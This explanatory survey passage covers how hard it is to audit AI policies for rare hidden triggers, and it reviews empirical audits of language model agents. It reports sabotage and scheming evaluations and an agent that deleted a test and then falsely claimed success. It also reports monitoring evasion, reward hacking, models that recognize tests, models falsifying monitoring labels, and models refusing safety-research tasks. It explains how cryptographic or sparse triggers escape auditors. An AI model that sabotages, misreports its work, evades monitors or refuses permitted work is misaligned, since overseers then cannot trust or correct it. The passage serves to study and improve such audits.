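Shihab and colleagues study how much an auditor gains by choosing which states to query. They consider policies that may behave differently but whose rewards are all within a tolerance ε of the best possible, so the auditor can't tell from the reward which one the developer has deployed. The auditor knows the candidate policies and must, with probability at least 2/3, name an occupancy within a total variation distance of 1/H of the true one, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon for a discount of γ.

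Occupancy Rashomon capacity measures how many different behaviors the candidates show. It is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius 1/H that cover the occupancies of all near-optimal candidates, so 1,024 balls correspond to a capacity of 10 bits. The name comes from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the many different models that can fit the same data about equally well. If the occupancies of M of these candidates are all more than 2/H apart, no ball contains two of them, so the capacity is at least log₂ M.

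An audit can be easy even when capacity is high, because one answer may rule out half the candidates. Shihab and colleagues therefore add a second condition, sparse signatures. A set of policies has b-sparse signatures if, in every state, all but at most b policies give the same answer.

### One unusual branch among 10,000

In the example with parallel branches, the start state leads with equal probability to one of M branches, each a corridor of 16M states. Every step earns the same reward, so all policies are optimal. There are M candidates, and the i-th takes an unusual action throughout branch i and the usual action everywhere else. At most one candidate takes an unusual action in any given state, so b is 1.

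An auditor who makes n exact queries identifies the policy with probability at most

(nb + 1)/M.

To prove this, suppose the developer picks one of the M candidates at random. As long as the auditor receives only usual answers, each query rules out at most b candidates, so n queries test at most nb of them. The deployed policy is among these with probability at most nb/M, and the proof generously assumes that the auditor then always identifies it. Otherwise, at least M − nb candidates remain that would all have given the same answers, and a guess is right with probability at most 1/(M − nb). The total is

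nb/M + (M − nb)/M · 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

It doesn't help to choose each query in light of earlier answers, because the auditor could have predicted every usual answer in advance.

For M = 10,000 and b = 1, an auditor who queries one state per branch, in any order, needs 6,666 queries to succeed with probability 2/3 and 9,499 to succeed with probability 95 percent. No strategy needs fewer. Someone who only watches ordinary runs needs about 11,000 runs for 2/3 and 30,000 for 95 percent, so choosing the states reduces the number of observations by at most a factor of about three here. The reduction is far larger if runs seldom reach the unusual branch. If one run in a billion enters it, 9,499 queries still find it with 95 percent probability, while watching would take three billion runs. But an auditor who missed such a branch would still have succeeded by the definition of Shihab and colleagues,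 because its occupancy is so low.

The paper's title calls such audits exponentially hard because the number of queries grows exponentially with the capacity (13.3 bits for 10,000 branches), not with the size of the environment (1.6 billion states here). The number becomes prohibitive if a branch opens only for a particular combination of conditions. Forty yes-or-no conditions have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a 2/3 chance of finding the right one would take 23 years at 1,000 queries a second.

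### When each query returns only one action

If a query returns one sampled action instead of all the action probabilities, a single answer may not reveal a deviation even in the right state. Shihab and colleagues model this with M candidate trigger states. The policy either draws its actions from a distribution p₀ in all of them or, in one unknown state, draws from p₁ instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence β of p₁ from p₀ measures how much evidence one sample provides on average. The auditor has to decide whether a trigger exists, and the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss may add up to at most 1/3. This takes on the order of M/β samples. If β is at most a constant times ρ²Δ², the number is at least on the order of

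M/(ρ²Δ²).

In the paper, ρ and Δ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set the signal's strength. They have a concrete role only in an example where an action normally has probability 1/2 and the trigger raises this to 1/2 + ρΔ. One could read ρ as the share of visits on which the trigger takes effect and Δ as the size of the change when it does. Halving either one quadruples the number of samples needed.

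The factor M appears because the auditor doesn't know where to look. With n samples spread over M states, only about n/M fall on the trigger, so the total evidence is about nβ/M. The constants in the proof give a minimum of (8/9)M/β samples. For 10,000 states, ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, β is about 0.0008 and the minimum is about 11 million samples, compared with 6,666 exact queries to identify the policy in the branch example. A practical method that scans all the states for the strongest signal needs more samples, by a factor that grows with log M, to avoid false alarms.

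### Hard and easy benchmarks

Shihab and colleagues compare the branches with a grid in which the agent must take a shortest route from one corner to the opposite one. All shortest routes earn the same reward, and their number grows exponentially with the grid's size.

| Environment | Optimal policies | Log₂ of that number | Exact queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 branches | 64 | 6.0 | 57, for 90% success |
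| 1,024 branches | 1,024 | 10.0 | 921, for 90% success |
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 6.1 | 8 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 3,432 | 11.7 | 14 |

The grid is easy because the auditor can query the start state, follow the answer to the next state, and repeat until it reaches the goal. Half of all routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half of them. In the 8 × 8 grid, b is therefore at least 1,716, and the lower bound is uninformative after two queries.

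They calculated these figures from the theory, but also trained policies on two standard tasks. In the first, a simulated robot finds its way through a maze. The random noise in its actions had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Detecting a shift of 0.1 in the average action at one of 160 waypoints would take on the order of 8,000 samples, or about 203,000 with a practical scan. A shift of 0.5 reduces these numbers to 320 and about 8,100.

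The second task was a version of the video game Breakout in which the trigger replaced the policy's preferred action with a worse one. This signal is strong, with β about 3.6, so for 100 candidate screens the formula M/β gives 28 samples. That is too few for any auditor, because 28 samples cover at most 28 screens and the permitted error requires covering at least 67. The formula is informative only when each sample provides little evidence.

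Shihab and colleagues inserted the triggers into the trained policies and tried several values of M instead of measuring it, so these experiments don't show that training produces policies that are hard to audit. They did measure how random the policies' actions are, which determines how well a trigger is hidden once it exists. They therefore present the results as applications of their formula, not as evidence that all such environments are hard.

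Nobody seems to have measured how sparse the signatures of trained policies are. Neural networks often respond similarly in similar states, which would make isolated deviations less likely. If each of 10,000 policies deviated in 100 of 10,000 places instead of one, b could be 100, and the lower bound would fall from 6,666 queries to 67. But someone who implants a trigger can try to make it as isolated as possible.

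### Staying close to a trusted policy

Shihab and colleagues propose a remedy that applies during training. The developer chooses a trusted policy with occupancy d₀ and subtracts a penalty from the reward of every other policy. If V is a policy's reward and d its occupancy, training then maximizes

V − κ · TV(d, d₀),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the trusted policy has the highest possible reward, V*, and training comes within α of the best penalized score. The trusted policy has no penalty and scores V*, so the trained policy scores at least V* − α. Its reward is at most V*, so its penalty is at most α and its distance from d₀ at most α/κ. With κ = αH, this distance is at most 1/H. All the policies that training might produce then lie in a single ball, and the capacity is zero.

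For a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes and α = 0.01, a penalty of κ = 0.02 leaves 16 possible routes. Raising κ to 0.05 leaves two, and raising it to 0.1 leaves only the trusted route. An entropy penalty, common in reinforcement learning, would not have this effect because it is the same for every deterministic policy.

The remedy requires a policy that is optimal and already trusted, so someone has to audit that policy first. The developer also has to measure distances between occupancies, which requires a reliable approximation when the state space is large. Zero capacity also does not exclude every deviation. With 10,000 branches, the permitted distance is about a tenth of one branch's occupancy, so the policy could still act differently in part of a branch.

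### Triggers that appear mostly in deployment

Srivastava studies triggers that are rare in tests but common in deployment. For example, a self-driving car may be tested almost entirely without snow and then used in a snowy region. The auditor wants to estimate the average loss in deployment, where each trip has a loss between 0 and 1. Let q be the share of tests that contain a trigger, r the share of deployment trips that do, and L the extra loss an unsafe policy incurs on trips with a trigger.

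With probability (1 − q)ᵐ, none of m random tests contains a trigger, and a safe policy gives the same results as an unsafe one. Their losses in deployment differ by rL, so any estimate is off by at least rL/2 for one of the two. For at least one of them, the average error is therefore at least

(rL/2)(1 − q)ᵐ.

Srivastava's own proof gives half this value. If snow occurs in one test in 10,000 but on half of all trips, and always causes a failure, the error is at least 0.23 after 1,000 tests and at least 0.012 after 30,000.

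Srivastava shows that choosing the tests does not help an auditor if the triggers are scattered at random, because any new input is then a trigger with probability q, however the auditor chose it. But the resulting error bound is small, at most qL/4 (0.000025 in the example), because randomly scattered triggers are also rare in deployment.

The error can be large if whoever deploys the policy knows where the triggers are. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct an example. Each input has two parts and is a trigger if a certain function turns the second part into the first. The deployer has a secret key that reverses the function and can use it to make every deployment input a trigger. If each part has 128 bits, a random test input is a trigger with probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and no efficient auditor without access to the function or the key does much better than guessing. The construction assumes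 that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a key, which nobody has proved.

### After the developer updates the model

An audit covers only the version that the auditor queried. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask how many samples an auditor needs to approve replacements as well. They concentrate on statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive decision. The owner announces a set of models that might replace the current one. In weak auditing, the auditor has to find one model in the set whose parity matches the current model's as closely as the set allows, and in strong auditing all models that match. If the set contains N models, weak auditing takes on the order of

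(18/ε²) · ln(8N/λ)

samples for a tolerance of ε and an error probability of λ. Setting both to 0.05 and the hidden constant to one gives about 86,000 samples for 1,000 models and 136,000 for a million.

This number grows only with the logarithm of N, while the number of queries in the branch example grows in proportion to M. Parity is an average over many people, so each sample helps estimate it for every model in the set, whereas a query to one branch tests only one policy. But parity is of little use for finding rare deviations, because reversing the decision for one in 10,000 members of a group changes parity by at most 0.0001.

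For infinite sets of models, Ajarra and Basu replace ln N with the SP dimension, which counts the different ways the models can treat people from the two groups. Straight-line classifiers can label three points in eight ways, but only five of these count as different treatments of the groups. Neither kind of audit is possible for sets so flexible that, for samples of any size, their models can produce every possible labeling. Measuring the parity of one existing model is still easy, because it requires estimating only two averages, which takes about 7,000 samples at the same tolerance. An auditor who can test each new model after the switch therefore doesn't need to approve a whole set in advance.

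Ajarra and Basu tested their method on data about criminal defendants and students. In these tests, the owner replaces a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the estimated parity was off by 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students.

Updates cause more trouble for an auditor looking for rare deviations. Yan and Zhang earlier proposed requiring the new model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of audited inputs. Ajarra and Basu object that this is too strict, because those answers almost determine the whole model. But for policies with sparse signatures the rule is too weak, because a policy that keeps its answers in 6,666 audited branches could still deviate in any of the other 3,334. Without the rule, the auditor has to repeat all the queries after each update, which comes to about 347,000 queries a year if updates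 are weekly.

### When the auditor can read the policy's internals

These query bounds don't apply to an auditor who can read the policy's internals. If the policy for the 10,000 branches is a short program that checks for branch number 4,711, anyone who reads it can find the deviation without any queries. An auditor who can recognize the function inside the policy can also construct one of Srivastava's cryptographic triggers by picking any second part and computing the matching first part.

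Nobody can read a large neural network like this, so the auditor must instead compute whether any valid input leads to a given output. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Better algorithms for 3-SAT could help in principle, but those of Anthropic and OpenAI provide no benefit at realistic sizes.

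Srivastava proposes a probe that reads a model's internal state and flags triggers. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 percent of triggers and 95 percent of other inputs. By Srivastava's formula, an auditor can then estimate the deployment loss to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence, from about 48,700 test samples and as many deployment samples. However, the proof treats every test sample as informative about the loss on triggers. If one test in 10,000 contains a trigger, only about five of the test samples do, and the probe wrongly flags about 2,400 others. An auditor who can run the policy on deployment samples doesn't need the probe, because averaging the loss over about 740 of them gives the same precision.

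Other researchers use a model's internals to estimate how often it produces a rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models and outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to give useful estimates. The most accurate approach, importance sampling, looks for inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having favored them. It fails if those inputs are too hard to find. A second approach, which needs no examples of the rare output, splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent, so that 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling.

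*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't run the network at all. It starts from the distribution of inputs and calculates approximate statistics for each layer's activations, such as averages and correlations, until it reaches the output. On networks with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 runs, and its relative error was below 30 percent even for events that occur about once in 570,000 runs. Both papers come from the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to build estimators of this kind that remain reliable against deliberate deception, and to train models until the estimated frequency of catastrophic behavior is acceptably low.

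So far the accuracy guarantees cover only networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that if the weights were trained, or chosen by an adversary, the auditor will also need a record of that process.

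## Applying the bounds to audits of language model agents

A language model agent works through a task in steps by writing text and using tools such as a file editor, and the record of one run is called a transcript. The earlier bounds hold for these agents as for any policy, but two transcripts almost never share more than their first few states, so even the smallest good region is very large. An auditor therefore has to sort states into categories first. Finding a concentrated region can then be easy, but it is hard to choose categories that separate the behavior of interest from ordinary behavior.

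### States that never repeat

A language model's next output can depend on the entire transcript so far, so the agent's state is that transcript. Once two runs differ by a single word, they never share a state again.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and chooses between two equally likely wordings at each. It has 2⁵⁰ possible transcripts, about 10¹⁵, and a region that captures 99 percent of them needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ states. Real agents have far more than two wordings per step. Finding SafeZone, whose running time grows with k*, would not finish in any practical amount of time. A region made of every state the auditor has ever recorded would capture almost none of the next day's transcripts.

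This chain is a tree, and the method of Funke and colleagues finds the best region of a tree exactly. But the method has to visit every state, and this tree has too many to visit.

### An audit with 200 categories

An auditor can replace each state with a label for what the agent is doing, such as "reads a file" or "edits a test". Each transcript becomes a set of labels. The labels don't form a Markov chain, but neither the sampling bounds nor the guarantee of Finding SafeZone requires one.

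With 200 categories there are 200 · 199 · 198/6 = 1,313,400 regions of three. To estimate the captured mass of all of them within two percentage points, with 99 percent confidence, the auditor needs

m = ln(2 · 1,313,400/0.01)/(2 · 0.02²) ≈ 24,200

transcripts. The search needs no clever algorithm. A computer counts how many transcripts have each possible set of up to three labels, then adds up, for each region, the counts of its seven nonempty subsets. That is about nine million lookups, which take less than a second. Because the computer has checked every region, the result also proves that no better region of three exists in these transcripts.

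Checking every region becomes impractical again when regions are larger. There are 2.2 × 10¹⁶ regions of ten categories, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 260 days. For regions of 20, it would take about 50 billion years. The data requirement grows much more slowly, to about 53,700 transcripts for regions of ten. An auditor may well need regions of this size, since a session that involves a dozen kinds of action does not fit into a region of three. The factor-two methods remain fast for regions of any size.

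### What the categories have to preserve

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a session in which an agent had to update a set of software tests. The agent deleted one test it could not convert, then told the user it had converted the tests. With the labels "edits tests", "runs code" and "reports to the user", this session looks the same as an honest one. The auditor's estimate of captured mass would be correct but would not reveal the deletion.

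More transcripts would not help. Suppose 30 percent of sessions have exactly these three labels, and the agent may secretly delete a test in any of them. Every statistic the auditor can compute from the labels is the same whether the agent deletes a test in none of these sessions or in all of them.

Splitting "edits tests" into "changes a test" and "deletes a test" would solve this problem, but someone has to think of the distinction first. Recording every distinction that might matter soon creates too many regions to check. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million categories and 1.9 × 10¹⁷ regions of three categories, which would take six years to check at a billion per second. Finding traps also requires suitable labels. If "runs a command" covers both a first attempt and a thousandth retry, the labels may not show that the agent is stuck.

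### Searching for a hidden behavior

In a common design for auditing language models, researchers train a model to have some unwanted behavior and then see whether an auditor who doesn't know the behavior can identify it. Like most practical audits of language models, this design doesn't measure captured mass.

In 2025, Anthropic built three auditing agents, which were language models with tools, and tested them on models of this kind. An investigator agent had to find the hidden goal of one model that would not admit to it. The agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. If attempts were independent, just four would include at least one success 43 percent of the time. So either the agents tended to make the same mistakes,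 or the outer loop often failed to recognize the right answer.

Another agent wrote tests for a behavior the researchers named in advance. In 88 percent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. A third agent held hundreds of probing conversations and found seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

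A single hidden goal is a narrow basis for comparing auditing methods. So Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behavior in two ways, through example conversations or through fictional documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It had up to ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was correct.

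With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The same technique without the helper gave no improvement, partly because the agent did not use it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Tools that read the model's internals helped somewhat on the easiest models but lowered the success rate on models trained more strongly against confessing. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

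The agent easily found behaviors that appear in almost every answer, such as flattery. It had much more trouble with a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. One tool helped by having the model write the user's messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The lower bounds on queries don't rule out this method, because they assume that ordinary answers contain no clue to where the trigger is, and this model's training had left one.

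These studies test whether queries can find a deviation. They don't estimate how often the behavior would occur in deployment, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the behavior is absent. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50 percent probability that a model has a hidden behavior, and treats an audit as a search that either finds the behavior or finds nothing. After finding nothing with the best AuditBench tool, the auditor should still put the probability at 30 percent. At the success rate for the hardest models, it would be 44 percent.

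Later results are better in some settings. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person working with an auditing agent examine five models. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Someone guessing at random would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so this is fairly good evidence of skill, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights that makes a model report what it learned in fine-tuning. They report the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. The method requires access to the model's weights.

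### Estimating how often a known behavior occurs

An auditor who already knows which behavior to look for can estimate how often it occurs. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Google's Gemini models as coding and research agents in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. An auditing model played out each scenario. The team's post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the rate rose to as much as 8 percent when the auditing model was told to provoke misbehavior instead of just observing.

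Estimating how often an agent commits sabotage is the same task as estimating the escape probability of a proposed region that contains every state without sabotage. An average over 17 scenarios does not show where the sabotage is concentrated. If the scenarios have equal weight, a rate of 2.5 percent could mean 2.5 percent in each, or 42.5 percent in one and none in the others. When a reader asked about another average, the team replied that it would depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and recommended studying specific cases instead.

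An investigator agent rebuilds a scenario and changes one detail at a time. In one scenario, the model summarizes a budget that recommends replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced the sabotage rate from 6.2 to 0.2 percent. The sentence therefore shifts the distribution of runs by at least six percentage points in total variation, more than most auditors would attribute to sampling error. The paper reports that making scenarios more realistic and removing such nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

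The sabotage may be mostly an artifact of the prompts, since the researchers attribute much of it to the model role-playing in scenarios it took to be fictional. But they also argue that excessive sensitivity to trigger phrases is itself a form of misalignment, because nobody can keep all such phrases out of real use.

The team also gave Gemini models real tasks in Google's internal safety code, where a misaligned model could weaken the monitoring of models like itself. Without special prompts, none of the models schemed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues likewise found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part. A refusal is weak evidence of what a model would do if it accepted the task, so an auditor should not count it as a successful test.

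Zhang instead measured behavior in real use, in 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2 percent of sessions. In the 4,990 sessions from a public dataset, the rate of severe monitoring evasion was 1.9 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Because these sessions are real deployment, auditors don't need to establish that they resemble it, but they can find a problem this way only after it has reached users.

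### Searching over categories of queries

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also uses categories, but to describe user requests rather than the agent's actions. The aim is to find kinds of ordinary requests that lead a model to violate a principle, such as not being sexist. Each category is a short description, such as "queries in Chinese that ask about family roles". One model proposes categories, another writes realistic queries for each, and a trained grader scores the target model's answers. The first two models were trained on 1.4 million public user queries, so the queries they produce resemble ones people actually send.

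They compared two search methods with random sampling. One uses reinforcement learning to propose categories that score higher. The other collects the worst answers found so far, asks a language model what their queries have in common, and tries new queries that share only some of those attributes. Each search could send 102,400 queries to the target. For GPT-4.1-Mini and the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best category from random sampling scored 1.46 on average, compared with 10.9 and 10.1 for the two searches. (The units are the grader's own and don't correspond to a frequency.)

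Some of the combinations found were unexpected. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often predicted that AI would rule humanity when a query asked for a long-range technology timeline, especially in Chinese and as a list. The search could not have tested every combination, because 200 attributes form about 65 million sets of four, and testing each with 16 queries would take a billion queries, about 10,000 times the budget. The search succeeds because queries with some of the attributes already score somewhat higher than others. If a trigger had no effect unless all four attributes were present, there would be no such differences to guide the search, and the lower bounds on queries would apply.

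An auditor should also retest the winning category on fresh queries, for the same reason as with a region chosen from recorded runs. If every category has a true violation rate of 5 percent and the auditor tests 6,400 of them with 16 queries each, about 45 will show at least four violations by chance.

The search finds categories where violations are severe, but doesn't measure how much real use falls into them. Suppose a model violates a principle in half of its answers in a category that makes up one in ten million queries, and in one of every thousand answers in a category that makes up 1 percent of queries. The search would favor the first category, even though the second produces 200 times as many violations.

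### Why these audits don't test the hardness results

None of these studies tests whether finding a concentrated region is computationally hard, because none looks for the smallest region that holds most runs, the best k states or a region that the agent seldom leaves. The AuditBench agent failed because it neglected useful tools, followed false leads or misread good evidence, not because it had too many sets of states to search. The success rates of 22 percent on the hardest models and 58 percent with the best tool are therefore not evidence for or against the hardness theorems.

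Implanted behaviors are also not worst-case instances. The training against confession in AuditBench makes a model less willing to describe its behavior but does not disguise which inputs trigger it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model, which may make these behaviors easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely. An experiment closer to the theory would plant a group of states that each have an ordinary visit probability and number of links, as the dishonest bank does with its derivatives, and measure how the auditor's success changes with the group's size.

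### Models that recognize tests

All the sampling guarantees assume that test runs come from the same distribution as deployment, or from one at a known distance from it. A model that recognizes tests can break this assumption even when the test tasks are copies of real ones.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on two earlier Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0 percent of test runs and identified the test in 12.5 percent when asked afterward. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.3 percent and 45.5 percent, respectively. The rate of spontaneous mentions is a lower limit on how often a model recognizes a test, and the rate when asked is closer to an upper limit because the question suggests the answer. For Opus 4.6, these limits are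 too far apart to be of much use.

If a model recognized tests at random, an audit would underestimate its misbehavior only modestly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of deployment runs, recognizes 45.5 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor would measure 1.1 percent. But a model may be most likely to recognize the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, and then the measured rate could be zero whatever the true rate. Recognition can also make behavior worse. The Gram researchers found that Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognized a test, but sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive.

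Discarding the tests that a model recognizes requires knowing which ones they are. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. In all six, a simple measurement of internal activity distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to prompts from an honesty test gave no sign of awareness, and the internal measurement hardly predicted which answers gave such a sign.

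Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol to label each answer, then checked three families of methods for detecting recognition from a model's internals against those labels. None was reliable, although the researchers regard this as an easy case. Recognition also varied widely between datasets. When the model's instructions identified it as one that uses the symbol, it marked 99.7 percent of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, 5.0 percent of a set of harmful requests and 14.8 percent of real conversations.

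Zhang notes that real traffic avoids the problem of models recognizing tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, each with shortcomings.

### Graders that err

Nobody can read tens of thousands of long transcripts, so auditors usually have a language model label them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation organization METR investigated an incident in which a swarm of agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and was still unsure whether the AI's account was right.

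Small labeling errors at each step add up over a transcript. If a grader mislabels 1 percent of steps, about 39 percent of 50-step transcripts contain at least one wrong label. The estimate of a region's captured mass could then be off by about 39 percentage points, and collecting more transcripts would not fix this. Random errors mostly make the estimate too low, because one wrong label is enough to make a run seem to leave the region.

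False alarms are a bigger problem for rare behaviors. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI graders caught about 98 percent of reward hacking, meaning attempts to score well by cheating, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If a grader catches a share a of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a behavior with true rate q leads it to flag

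a · q + f · (1 − q)

of all transcripts. For a = 0.98, f = 0.03 and q = 0.02, that is 4.9 percent, with the same ratio of false alarms to catches. An auditor who knows a and f can solve for q. But if the auditor knows only that f lies between 2 and 4 percent, the answer could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent. Both Gram and Zhang report rates of about this size, so their accuracy depends at least as much on the graders as on the number of runs.

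The correction also assumes that the grader's errors do not depend on what is at stake, which may be wrong when the grader is itself a language model. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes frontier models that falsified labels used for monitoring AI, in simulated deployments designed to reveal such failures. A grader that did this in a real audit would miss more of the important cases than its measured error rate suggests.
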